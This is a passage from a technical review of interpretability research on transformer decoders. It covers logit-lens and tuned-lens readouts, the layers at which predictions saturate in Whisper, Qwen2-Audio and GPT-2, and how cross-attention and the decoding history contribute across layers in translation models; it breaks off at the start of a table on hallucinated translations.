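On 100 questions, the logit lens and the coda lens gave opposite results. At R4 the logit lens produced words like "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", and almost none of its top five tokens were numbers. The coda lens, applied to the same states, nearly always gave numbers. At R1 the logit lens mostly gave digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Someone using only the logit lens would conclude that the sum disappears from the model's state once per round and returns at the next block.

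The likely cause is that the model uses the states differently. R4 is the only block in the loop whose output goes to the coda, and this happens only after the last round. In earlier rounds, its output goes back to R1. Lu and colleagues suggest that this double role may force R4 to represent things differently from the other blocks. The coda lens suits R4 because the coda was trained on R4's output, not R1's. A more powerful lens is therefore not necessarily more reliable, and Lu and colleagues advise judging a lens layer by layer.

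The test for step-by-step working used each lens only at the block where it worked best, R3 for the logit lens and R4 for the coda lens, on 67 questions that the model answered correctly. If the model computed 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, the intermediate result 6 should rise through the ranks before the answer 7 does. This time both lenses showed the two numbers rising together in the first few rounds, so neither gave clear evidence of step-by-step working.

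## At which layer does the decoder settle on a token?

In a chart of top tokens, the upper rows often repeat the same word. The saturation layer is the lowest row of that unbroken run. A simpler definition is also in circulation, and it can give a different layer. Let $v_t^\ell$ be the top-ranked token at decoder layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and let $L$ be the last layer. The simpler definition takes the first layer that matches the final token:

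$$m_t=\min\{\ell : v_t^\ell = v_t^L\}$$

The saturation layer requires every later layer to match as well:

$$s_t=\min\{\ell : v_t^j = v_t^L \ \text{ for all } j \text{ with } \ell\le j\le L\}$$

Suppose a speaker says "white lice", and a five-layer speech decoder has already written "white". The top tokens for the next word might be:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | the | rice | lice | rice | rice |
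| Matches layer 5? | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

The first match is at layer 2, but "rice" loses first place at layer 3, then regains it at layer 4 and keeps it, so $m_t=2$ and $s_t=4$. The transcript is wrong, but this doesn't affect either value because both definitions compare a layer with the model's final choice. The first match is never later than the saturation layer. If the two differ, another token ranked first at some layer between them.

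*IG-Lens* (2026) points out that a token's probability under the logit lens doesn't rise steadily with depth, so such reversals are to be expected. A first match can also be a coincidence. In a transcript of laughter, "ha" follows "ha", so the input token and the next token are the same. If the lens returns the input token at layer 1, that counts as the first match, even though the decoder hasn't done much computation yet.

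Glazer and colleagues describe the stable version in words, as the earliest decoder layer whose top prediction matches the final output "and remains stable", but their formula is the one for $m_t$, which has no condition on later layers. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 has the same wording and formula. Their code may have followed either. If it followed the formula, their saturation layers are lower bounds on $s_t$.

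A smaller difference concerns tokens that reach first place only at the last layer. The definition above gives them $s_t=L$, but *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) counts them as not saturating, because it requires saturation by layer $L-1$. An average that leaves these tokens out will be lower than one that counts them as $L$.

### Whisper and Qwen2-Audio

Glazer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the decoders of two speech models, Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio. Whisper-large-v3 has 32 decoder layers. Qwen2-Audio has about 8.2 billion parameters and uses Whisper's encoder with frozen weights. It places the encoder's output before the text as a prefix, and a language model processes both through self-attention, without cross-attention. The researchers used 100 randomly chosen recordings in each of six languages (English, French, Spanish, German,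 Chinese and Italian) from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech.

In both models, the average probability of the final token stays low until about layer 20, then climbs steeply and is high in the last three layers. According to Glazer and colleagues, predictions stabilise at around layer 25. Whisper's curves look similar in all six languages, with slightly higher probabilities for English and the lowest for Chinese. Qwen2-Audio gives much higher probabilities in English and Chinese than in the other four languages, starting at earlier layers.

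Qwen2-Audio generally gives the final token a higher probability than Whisper does, yet Whisper tends to saturate earlier. Both can be true because saturation depends on rank, and a token can rank first with a probability of 2% if every other token has less, or second with 40%. From around layer 20, the second-ranked token keeps a probability of about 10% in Qwen2-Audio but stays close to zero in Whisper. A more probable second token can more easily overtake the first, which may be why Qwen2-Audio saturates later.

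At layer 1, Whisper's lowest layer, the top token has a probability of 1. The top probability then drops to almost zero and begins to rise again only around layer 22, eventually reaching an average of about 0.8. Glazer and colleagues don't identify the layer-1 token, but it may well be the input token, because Whisper uses the same matrix to embed and score tokens.

In the layers between, the top token's probability is near zero because the lens spreads probability over more than 50,000 tokens. Tiny differences then determine which token ranks first, so a first match at layer 12 could easily be luck. The decoder may not have settled on a token in these layers, or the plain logit lens may read them badly, as it did in BLOOM. A tuned lens for Whisper would help distinguish these explanations, but Glazer and colleagues used only the plain lens.

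### Candidates that sound alike

Glazer and colleagues compared the final token with the top five tokens at every layer, first by sound and then by meaning, to see what the other candidates are before the decoder settles on a token.

The sound comparison uses an error rate computed on phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. After each token is converted to phonemes, the error rate is the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, relative to its length. Swapping two sounds of the same family, such as two vowels, counts as half a change. "Lice" differs from "rice" in one sound out of three, so its error rate is 33%, or 17% if the two sounds count as one family. The measure is somewhat noisy because the conversion requires guessing each token's language from very little text.

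The error rate starts very high at layer 1, changes little until about layer 21, and then falls sharply. Whisper has a lower error rate than Qwen2-Audio throughout. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the remaining candidates also sound more like the final token from around layer 25.

Part of this fall may be automatic. Once the final token ranks first, the average may include its distance from itself, which is zero. If five candidates were equally distant, replacing one with the final token would lower the average by a fifth, even if the other four sounded no more like it than before. Only a larger fall would show that the other four had moved closer.

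The scores for similarity of meaning have the same problem. Glazer and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine between word vectors from fastText, a separate tool. A token's cosine with itself is 1, so the score rises when the final token is among the top five candidates. Whisper scored higher than Qwen2-Audio at most layers, although Qwen2-Audio contains a full language model. If Whisper's final token enters the top five earlier, as its earlier saturation suggests, this would raise its similarity scores and lower its error rates even if the two models' other candidates did not differ.

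### Signs of later tokens

Glazer and colleagues also checked whether, at the position where token $s$ is due, the correct tokens for $s+1$ to $s+5$ were already among the top ten. Qwen2-Audio often ranks the token for $s+1$ in the top ten from about layer 21, and to some extent the one for $s+2$. In Whisper, the token for $s+1$ starts to appear in the top ten more often only around layer 29, but the rise is steeper.

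These results don't establish that either decoder plans ahead. Frequent words such as "the" will often be in the top ten by chance, and they are also often the next word. A comparison with tokens from unrelated transcripts would show how much of the effect is due to chance. In Whisper, the effect could also arise because cross-attention may take in audio that already includes the start of the next word.

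Glazer and colleagues tested Japanese separately and found an unusual pattern in Whisper. From about layer 27, the top ten contain the tokens at even offsets ($s+2$, $s+4$) more often than those at odd offsets. At layer 1, the odd offsets do unexpectedly well. The paper doesn't explain this pattern. One possible explanation is that the tokenizer often splits Japanese characters into two pieces, so similar tokens recur at every second position. The most recent input token, $s-1$, would then resemble $s+1$ and $s+3$, and a layer that returns its input would score well at those offsets.

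### Do the runners-up settle in order?

Lioubashevski and colleagues asked what the layers above the saturation layer still do, given that they no longer change the top token. They extended the definition of saturation to the whole ranking by defining the $k$-th saturation layer, $l^k$, as the layer from which the $k$-th ranked token stays the same. In one example from GPT2-XL, the 48-layer GPT-2, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third place at layer 46.

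They computed these layers for the top five places in GPT2-XL, in an image classifier called ViT-L/16, and in the decoder of Whisper-large, the last on 5,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. To measure order, they used a strict version of Kendall's $\tau$. For each token, it compares every pair of places. A pair counts as concordant if the higher place settles at an earlier layer, and as discordant otherwise, including when both settle at the same layer. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

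$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

If the first three places settle at layers 25, 27 and 27, two pairs are in order and the third is a tie, so $\tau=(2-1)/3\approx0.33$.

| Model | Layers | Average $\tau$ | Tokens with $\tau>0$ | Classifier accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 48 | 0.187 | 67.4% | 91.4% | 20% |
| GPT2-XL, untrained | 48 | 0.082 | 49.5% | 86.1% | 33.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 | 0.149 | 58.9% | 63.8% | 20% |
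| Whisper-large | 32 | 0.210 | 63.8% | 52.7% | 25% |

Lioubashevski and colleagues also shuffled the saturation layers of each token, and found that the real averages were higher than chance would explain ($p<0.001$). But the order is only a tendency. A $\tau$ of 0.210 means that about 60% of the pairs are in order for an average token in Whisper. The number of places compared varies from token to token, so the small differences between models mean little.

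In Whisper, the average saturation layer rises in order only up to the third place. Lioubashevski and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the encoder's influence on every decoder layer blurs the transition from settling one place to settling the next. Another possible cause is that too few layers remain after the first place settles. They analysed only tokens whose first place settles within the lowest 85% of the layers, which means by layer 27 in Whisper. A token whose first place settles at layer 27 leaves four layers (28 to 31) for the other four places, compared with seven in GPT2-XL. This can hardly be the whole explanation, though, because the image classifier has only three layers left and still shows a clear order.

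The 85% limit also restricts what the Whisper result covers. If predictions in Whisper-large settle at around layer 25 on average, as Glazer and colleagues report for the v3 model, many tokens probably settle after layer 27. The analysis leaves these tokens out, and the paper gives no count of them. They may well be the difficult ones, such as rare names or words in noisy recordings.

### A separate task for each place?

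Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model settles its top-ranked tokens one at a time. Task 1 is to find the top token, task 2 is to find the second, and so on, and the model moves to the next task at each saturation layer. To test whether the hidden state shows which task is under way, they labelled each state by task and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label. They balanced the layers within each class so that the classifier couldn't succeed merely by recognising which layer a state came from.

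Accuracy was 91.4% for GPT2-XL, with five tasks to choose from, and 52.7% for Whisper, with four tasks, which is about twice chance. The Whisper set-up is also inconsistent. The paper lists layers 29 to 32 as the source of the training states. If every token in the analysis had settled by layer 27, none of those states could belong to task 1, yet the paper reports 52% accuracy for that task. Either the 85% limit didn't apply here or one of the layer ranges is wrong.

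The stronger reason for caution is that the pattern also appears in an untrained model. Lioubashevski and colleagues repeated the analysis on a GPT2-XL with random weights, which has learned nothing about language and so has no meaningful second choice to compute. Its top tokens still tended to settle in order up to the fourth place, and the classifier reached 86.1% with three tasks.

Simple arithmetic in the residual stream could produce some of this order. If the four highest logits are 10, 8, 7.5 and 7.4, and the next layer shifts each by at most 0.3, the top token stays first, but the third and fourth can swap. Among tens of thousands of random scores, the gaps tend to be widest at the very top, so first place should usually settle before fourth place does. The top token can also only move down, while the third can move up or down.

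Lioubashevski and colleagues take the result to mean that ordered saturation is built into the Transformer architecture. They may be right, but then finding the order in a trained model is not evidence that training produced a procedure for choosing first one token and then the next. Training does seem to strengthen the order, because $\tau$ is more than twice as high in the trained GPT2-XL. When that model's top-ranked token was wrong, its second-ranked token was right 32.0% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17.1% of the time if it was still changing at the last layer.

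### Moving a settled state

To test for a switch directly, Lioubashevski and colleagues moved hidden states between positions in GPT2-XL. They chose pairs of positions in the same text, at most 40 tokens apart, where the model's final prediction was the same but the saturation layers were at least 10 layers apart. In one pair, the model predicts "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction settles at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". They used the output of layer 25 at "wanted" as the input to layer 26 at "the". If the state contains a signal that the first task is finished, "artist" should settle at layer 26 instead of 40.

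Lioubashevski and colleagues did this for 200 pairs, using states from five layers below the saturation layer to five layers above it. States from below the saturation layer almost never made the prediction settle at the layer where they were inserted, while states from the saturation layer or above often did. The graph looks like a step, which they interpret as a switch that turns on at saturation and stays on.

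Roughly this step could appear without any switch. A state taken four layers below saturation does not yet have "artist" as a stable top token, and presumably needs several more layers to get there wherever it is placed. A state from the saturation layer already has "artist" on top, and the layers above kept it there in the original run. They will probably do the same at the new position, which also ends in "artist". The experiment shows that a settled state remains settled in a similar context, but it doesn't isolate a signal separate from the token.

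Lioubashevski and colleagues also ran the experiment on Whisper-large, with 200 pairs. Because LibriSpeech recordings are short, the researchers no longer required both positions to share a context and accepted a difference of five saturation layers. The pattern was similar but less abrupt, because the effect kept growing in the layers after saturation. Here, too, both runs end in the same token. The cross-attention in the upper layers therefore draws on audio that supports the inserted prediction, so the experiment can't show whether a settled token would stay the same if the audio contradicted it.

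### Gradual refinement or a sudden decision?

The top-ranked token can only change abruptly, even if the logits change gradually. If the logit for "rice" rises by 0.1 per layer while the logit for "lice" stays the same, the chart shows a sudden switch from "lice" to "rice" at the layer where the logit for "rice" becomes larger. Sharp transitions are therefore compatible with iterative refinement, although Lioubashevski and colleagues argue that they count against it.

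Averaging over tokens, by contrast, can make sudden decisions look gradual. If ten tokens each jump from 0 to 100% probability at a single layer, the first at layer 20, the second at layer 21, and so on up to layer 29, their average probability rises by ten percentage points per layer. The steep but continuous climb that Glazer and colleagues found in Whisper could therefore come from either gradual refinement or sudden decisions.

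In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe decoder-only models as guessing a token and then refining the guess. They applied the tuned lens to four of these models reading passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens in English ranked first more than 75% of the time, although these tokens made up about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80% of these early top tokens had changed by the last layer.

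The depth at which the right token appeared depended on the kind of word. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. When an answer had three tokens, as "New York City" does, the first token needed the most layers. In Pythia, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Gupta and colleagues measured both the first and the last time a token crossed a given rank, which corresponds to the difference between $m_t$ and $s_t$, and found the same overall pattern.

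The early guesses depend heavily on the lens. With the plain logit lens, rare tokens dominate the lowest layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the lens's poor readings there. To check the tuned lens for bias, they retrained it with the influence of the word "the" on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers, which makes a simple training artefact less likely. Still, a lens trained to predict the final output will do best by choosing frequent words whenever a state contains little information, so "the" at layer 1 may come from the lens rather than the model.

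*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the plain logit lens because a tuned lens accounts for processing in later layers. Lioubashevski and colleagues add that a tuned lens could hide changes among the lower-ranked tokens. The saturation layer therefore depends on both the model and the lens, so results from different lenses aren't comparable.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, report a much more abrupt process. They gave multiple-choice questions to four instruction-trained models and used the logit lens to rank only the four answer letters. The average rank of the eventual answer improved most at layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B and 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B. Each model's layer was the same on three sets of questions. On the fourth and hardest set, it moved from 18 to 23 in Llama and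 from 32 to 33 in Granite.

Every curve has a steepest step, so its size matters more than its existence as evidence that the model settles there. On a test of everyday knowledge, the average rank of Qwen's eventual answer went from 2.42, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, to 1.01 at layer 25. An average that low means the eventual answer already ranked first on nearly every question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 87%, and was 86% at the final layer. Llama changed less abruptly. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 24% to 63% at layer 18 but reached 80% at the final layer, so many of its answers changed after layer 18.

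Multiple-choice questions also make a sudden jump more likely. Before the decision layer, the four answer letters may rank far down the full vocabulary, where their relative order is noise. Part of the jump may be the letters becoming readable to the logit lens. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options rose into the top ranks in the first half of the model, and that the leading option kept changing after that. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that their effect was less pronounced in open-ended arithmetic problems. Qwen's top token still stabilised around layer 25, but the other candidates showed no clear pattern.

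Gupta and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. They took a hidden state from a model judging whether a text was positive or negative and put it into the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. With states from low layers, the model still answered with a letter. With states from beyond a middle layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The kind of answer is apparently fixed partway through the layers, and the choice between the options can come later. For decoder-only models, the evidence suggests that some answers settle within a layer or two when the options are few, while ordinary text settles at depths that vary widely from word to word.

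### What nobody has yet tested in translation decoders

None of these four studies includes a translation model. Xu and colleagues studied one but scored each layer's agreement with a reference, which doesn't show when a prediction settles. The saturation results for encoder-decoders come from Whisper, whose task is unusual because the output follows the input in order and nearly word for word.

Function words may not appear as early in translation. In English text, "the" is often easy to predict. But to translate "the dog" into German, a decoder has to choose among "der", "die" and "das", and the right choice depends on the gender of a noun it hasn't written yet. A German article might therefore settle as late as the noun. Grouping saturation layers by word type would show whether it does, if the study used the stable definition and included the tokens that settle last.

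A researcher could also test the suspected influence of the encoder directly by switching off cross-attention in the layers above the first saturation layer and checking whether Whisper's second- to fifth-ranked tokens then settle in order. The injection experiment could place a state that has settled on "rice" into a run where the speaker says "lice". If the output stayed "rice", the upper layers would be preserving the earlier choice. If it changed to "lice", the audio could still correct the decoder after its top token had apparently settled.

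## What do cross-attention and the words already written contribute at each decoder layer?

The saturation layer shows when a decoder settles on a token, but not where the information came from. Each decoder layer can draw on the words already written, through self-attention, and on the source, through cross-attention. When "Hund" becomes the top prediction at layer 4, the words already written may have indicated that a masculine noun comes next, and the source that the noun means "dog". Much of the direct evidence dates from 2020 and comes from translation models with six decoder layers and about 60 million parameters. The tests on newer encoder-decoder models mostly involve speech.

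### Bypassing one sub-layer at a time

The layer-0 baseline described earlier comes from Xu and colleagues, who read every encoder and decoder layer of their six-layer English-German model. For each layer, they trained a separate 512-by-512 projection in front of the frozen unembedding and measured how often the reference token ranked first under teacher forcing.

Encoder states are in source order, so each one first has to be paired with a target token. For this, Xu and colleagues used the decoder's own cross-attention weights. Each of the six decoder layers has eight attention heads, which are separate attention computations that run in parallel, so every sentence comes with 48 tables of weights. They learned how much to trust each table, merged all 48 into one alignment matrix $A$, and used it to rearrange the encoder states $E$:

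$$T_E = A^{\top} E$$

If the merged weights for "Hund" are 0.8 on "dog" and 0.1 on each of the other two words, the state that should predict "Hund" is 0.8 times the encoder state for "dog" plus 0.1 times the encoder state for each of the other two words.

To find out what the decoder's sub-layers contribute, they skipped either self-attention or cross-attention in the layer under study and let the state pass through on the residual connection. The results are percentages, with the loss from each bypass in brackets:

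| Layer | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder, self-attention bypassed | Decoder, cross-attention bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.73 | 13.72 | | |
| 1 | 41.85 | 20.52 | 17.46 (−3.06) | 16.47 (−4.05) |
| 2 | 43.75 | 26.06 | 21.03 (−5.03) | 22.91 (−3.15) |
| 3 | 45.49 | 34.13 | 26.68 (−7.45) | 27.79 (−6.34) |
| 4 | 47.14 | 55.00 | 39.43 (−15.57) | 35.32 (−19.68) |
| 5 | 48.35 | 66.14 | 62.60 (−3.54) | 55.84 (−10.30) |
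| 6 | 49.22 | 70.80 | 70.13 (−0.67) | 69.03 (−1.77) |

Layer 4 raises accuracy more than any other decoder layer, from 34.13% to 55.00%. Without cross-attention in that layer, accuracy is 35.32%, so almost all of the gain disappears. Without self-attention, it is 39.43%, so most of the gain disappears. The two losses add up to 35.25 points, but the complete layer adds only 20.87, so they can't be separate shares of the gain. The likely reason is that cross-attention forms its query from the state that self-attention has just updated, and without that update the query may pick out the wrong source word.

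At layer 1, skipping self-attention or cross-attention causes similar drops, 3.06 and 4.05 points. At layer 5, skipping self-attention causes a drop of 3.54 points, while skipping cross-attention causes a drop of 10.30, nearly all of the layer's 11.14-point gain. By that depth, the state seems to contain most of the information it needs from the decoding history but still benefits from more information from the source. At layer 6, skipping either one has little effect.

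### What a bypass leaves in place

A bypass at layer 5 leaves in place the source information that layers 1 to 4 have already added to the state, so the 55.84% accuracy there doesn't mean that a decoder can predict over half of a translation without the source. Only a bypass at layer 1 cuts off the source completely, and accuracy there is 16.47%.

Self-attention has a similar complication because, from layer 2 upwards, the states at earlier positions have already been through cross-attention. When the decoder is about to write "Hund", for example, self-attention can fetch what an earlier position has collected about "The" or "dog". The column for bypassed self-attention therefore measures the loss of this source information as well as the loss of the German words.

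The measured loss from a bypass also depends on the readout. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (Yan, Meng and Zhou, 2022) partly repeated the experiment with the same language pair and model design, but read the decoder states with what is in effect the logit lens, without a trained projection. This gave 0.0% at layer 1, compared with 20.52% with the projection. The figures were 32.6% and 55.00% at layer 4, and 69.4% and 70.80% at layer 6. So a low decoder layer contains usable information that the plain unembedding can't recover, as Belrose and colleagues also found in some language models.

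Yan and colleagues found that bypassing cross-attention at layer 6 reduced accuracy on a set of talks from 68.0% to 5.4%. In the English-German table above, the same bypass causes a drop of 1.77 points. The difference in texts can't explain such a large gap. The state after layer 5 gave 59.0% on the same talks, so the damaged layer 6 made a fairly readable state almost unreadable. The source information from the lower layers was presumably still present, but in a form the unembedding was never trained on. A projection trained on such states can correct for this. With the plain unembedding, the measured effect of a bypass combines the loss of the information the sub-layer would have added with the harm from feeding the next step an unfamiliar input.

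### How much translation has the encoder done?

Projecting the source embeddings, before any encoder layer has run, gives the right target token 40.73% of the time. The decoder doesn't exceed this accuracy until layer 4. Xu and colleagues conclude that translation begins in the embeddings and continues through the encoder.

The comparison between the two columns favors the encoder, though. Encoder states are aligned to positions in the target sentence using the attention weights of the full trained decoder, which has access to the source and the reference prefix. Decoder layer 1 has to find the right source word without that help. To measure how much the alignment contributes, Xu and colleagues kept it but replaced the encoder with one that had random weights. Both the embeddings and the top layer of the random encoder scored 23.66%. Random vectors still differ from one word to the next,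 so a projection can presumably learn that the vector for "dog" tends to go with "Hund". Compared with that baseline, training adds about 17 points at the embeddings and 26 at the top encoder layer.

They also removed the alignment and the decoder. They passed each encoder state through its trained projection and the unembedding, and used the top tokens, in source order, as the translation. They scored it with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The top encoder layer scored 13.45, against 33.26 for the full model under the same scoring. When BLEU counted only single words, the scores were 48.6 and 62.0. The encoder states evidently contain many of the right words, and the decoder contributes most by forming them into a German sentence.

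About 14% of the English word pieces in the training data also occur in the German translation of the same sentence, which could inflate all of these numbers. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the study from Czech to English. The encoder went from 41.87% to 49.39% and the decoder from 16.26% to 67.10%, again with the largest jump at layer 4. Bypassing self-attention in that layer lowered the score by 8.31 points, and bypassing cross-attention lowered it by 15.12. Self-attention mattered slightly more than cross-attention at layers 2 and 3 in the English-German model, but slightly less in the Czech-English model.

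If the lower decoder layers do so little, a model might work with fewer of them. A model with ten encoder layers and two decoder layers reached a BLEU of 28.47, compared with 27.96 for a model with six of each, and translated 2.32 times as fast, since only the decoder runs again for every output token. With a single decoder layer, the score fell to 27.02. A model with 18 encoder layers and four decoder layers reached 29.38 and was still 1.38 times as fast as the six-and-six model, but it had 47% more parameters, so its gain can't all be due to how the layers are divided.

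A six-layer decoder may have layers to spare and spread over four layers what it could do in one or two. This seems a more likely explanation of these results than the one Xu and colleagues give, which is that the encoder already does some of the translation. In their model with ten encoder layers and two decoder layers, the top encoder layer scores 50.35%, hardly more than the 49.22% of the shorter encoder, so by this measure the deeper encoder does almost no extra word translation. Yet the two decoder layers reach 37.42% and 68.77%. The second decoder layer depends heavily on the source. Bypassing cross-attention there lowers the score by 28.10 points, compared with 6.76 for self-attention.

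### Gathering context, then aligning words

Bypassing cross-attention at a layer shows that it matters there but reveals little about what information it brings in. Yang and colleagues examined the outputs of individual sub-layers in six-layer models for English-German, English-Chinese and English-French. Their reconstruction probe is a one-layer Transformer decoder that receives one sub-layer's outputs for a whole sentence. The more easily the probe reconstructs the source or target sentence, the more information about that sentence the outputs must contain.

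Information about the target increases all the way up the decoder, while information about the source increases in the lower layers and decreases in the highest ones. Both curves follow the output of cross-attention, which turns slightly before the state of the whole layer does. Self-attention hardly changes either amount.

Yang and colleagues then examined which words cross-attention selects. For each target word, they took the source word with the highest attention weight and compared these pairs with alignments made by people. The alignment error rate is 0 when the two agree perfectly. They also computed a cumulative coverage, the share of source words that at least one target word has selected in layer $i$ or any layer below it:

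$$C_{\le i} = \frac{|A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_i|}{N}$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of source words selected at layer $i$, and $N$ is the number of words in the source. In the lower layers, coverage rises quickly while the alignments are poor. The alignments then improve, and for both English-German and English-Chinese the error is lowest at layer 5, at less than 0.4. Yang and colleagues conclude that cross-attention collects context from across the source in the lower layers and picks out the word to translate in the higher layers. For English-German they put the change at layer 4, where Xu and colleagues found the largest jump in accuracy.

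Coverage alone is weak evidence for the first half of this conclusion, because attention that picked words at random would produce similar coverage. If each of 20 target words picked one of 20 source words at random in each layer, they would cover on average 64% of the source after one layer and 87% after two, with very poor alignments. The probe is better evidence, because if low layers attended at random, it would be odd for their outputs to allow an increasingly good reconstruction of the source. As with any probe, though, the model may not use all the information that the probe recovers.

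### Training a decoder without a sub-layer

Yang and colleagues also trained new models from scratch with sub-layers removed. Without self-attention in any decoder layer, the alignment error for English-German rose from 0.37 to 0.54, and BLEU fell from 27.45 to 22.76. Such a decoder has access only to the source and the last word it wrote. If the source contains "the" twice, the decoder has no record of which one it has already translated, so its queries will often be ambiguous. This fits the large combined loss at layer 4 in the bypass experiment. The BLEU score of 22.76 suggests that a model can still produce much of a translation from the source and a single preceding word.

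Putting cross-attention before self-attention did not hurt translation quality. BLEU was 27.61 for English-German and rose by 1.38 points for English-Chinese. The decoder needs both sub-layers, but their order within a layer matters little.

The feed-forward sub-layer was the least necessary, although it has twice as many parameters as either attention sub-layer. Models without it scored 0.16 BLEU points lower for English-German (27.45 to 27.29) and 0.32 lower for English-French, but 0.91 higher for English-Chinese. Larger models without it scored lower for all three pairs, by 0.46, 0.29 and 0.13 points respectively. Yang and colleagues lacked the resources to search for different training settings, which they suspect these larger models needed.

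These models were trained without the feed-forward sub-layer, so the rest of the network could learn to do its work. In a model trained with feed-forward sub-layers, they may well do something important, and deleting them after training could be ruinous. Bypassing a sub-layer tests how much a trained model depends on it, whereas retraining tests whether a model of this kind can learn to do without it, so the two results can differ widely.

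### Dividing one prediction between source and history

Both experiments give averages over thousands of tokens. Attribution methods try to divide a single prediction among the inputs. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, do so with a method called ALTI+, which uses the fact that a state after cross-attention is a sum of vectors. One vector comes from each source position, and one is the decoder state from before cross-attention, which the residual connection carries through. (Layer normalisation can be split up in the same way, apart from a constant.) A vector gets a large share if it is close to the sum. With $y$ for the sum and $T_j$ for one of its parts,

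$$c_j = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_j\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_k\|_1\big)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's numbers.

Take a decoder with two numbers per state that has written "Der" and is about to write "Hund". The state after cross-attention is $(5, 4)$, so $\|y\|_1 = 9$, and it consists of these parts:

| Part | Vector | Distance from (5, 4) | 9 minus distance | Share |
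|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | (1, 0) | 8 | 1 | 10% |
| "dog" | (3, 2) | 4 | 5 | 50% |
| "sleeps" | (−1, 0) | 10 | −1, set to 0 | 0% |
| State before cross-attention | (2, 2) | 5 | 4 | 40% |

The source positions get 60% and the decoder's own state gets 40%. That 40% comes from self-attention over the history, and the method splits it by the same formula. If the start marker accounts for a quarter of it and "Der" for three quarters, they get 10% and 30% of the layer's output.

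In the first decoder layer the split ends there. Higher up, the states at the two history positions contain source information of their own. Suppose that a second layer has the same shares, and that the states it receives are 70% source at the start marker and 60% source at "Der". The source then gets

$$0.60 + 0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.85$$

and the history keeps 15%. In this example, 25 of the 85 points reach the state through self-attention, which is the second-hand route that complicated the bypass results.

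The shares for the source positions need one more correction, because the encoder has mixed the source words with each other. Ferrando and colleagues found that 41% of a final encoder state comes from the word at its own position in a six-layer German-English model, and 47% in a multilingual model with 12 encoder layers. At 41%, the 50% share for the "dog" vector includes only about 20 percentage points from the word "dog" itself.

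The method leaves out the feed-forward sub-layers. It also assigns no contribution to a part that opposes the result, such as "sleeps" in the example, even though the state would have been different without it.

### How the balance changes over a sentence

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, start at the other end of the network. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, takes the logit of the top token as a total of 1 and hands it down from each unit of the network to the units that fed it. Leaving out the bias term, unit $j$ passes relevance to its input $i$ in proportion to the positive contribution $z_{ij}^+$:

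$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j \cdot \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}$$

Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive 0.6, 0.2 and 0. At each decoder layer, some relevance passes to the encoder through cross-attention. At the bottom, the shares of the source tokens and the tokens already written sum to 1.

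Voita and colleagues applied this to English-French models with 1,000 sentence pairs at a time. The source's share fell steadily as the translation got longer and dropped sharply at the end marker. They attribute this to the longer prefix, which leaves less doubt about which source words to use but makes fluency more demanding. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source tokens. During training, the source's influence first decreased, then increased, then changed direction again as the model slowly converged.

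These results give the balance for the whole network, so they don't show at which decoder layer the source enters. They also depend on counting only positive contributions. Voita and colleagues did this because a version that included negative ones produced patterns that did not look reasonable to them. The choice is understandable, but it means they selected the method partly because its results matched expectations.

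*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) reports the same decline over the sentence in a large language model that translates from Chinese to English. This model processes the source through self-attention, so the decline probably comes more from generating the translation one word at a time than from the encoder-decoder design.

### Translations that lose touch with the source

Translation models sometimes hallucinate, writing a fluent sentence that has almost nothing to do with the source. A common explanation is that the decoder relies too heavily on the words it has already written. Voita and colleagues tested this by giving the decoder the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. Even one wrong token reduced the source's share of the contribution at all later positions. The reduction was smallest in a model whose training had scored its own complete translations, which exposed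 it to its own mistakes. Ferrando and colleagues likewise found that the source contributed little to hallucinated translations, and *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) reports that a low source contribution can also reveal faulty output from decoder-only models.

Which part of the network fails first? Yan and colleagues looked for an answer with the probes of Xu and colleagues. They trained a model on news and tested it on 7,883 sentences from talks. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it had practically no words or word pairs in common with the reference, which gave 652 cases. Then they compared the probe's accuracy on those cases with its accuracy on the full set:

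| State | All sentences | Hallucinated cases |
|---|---|---|
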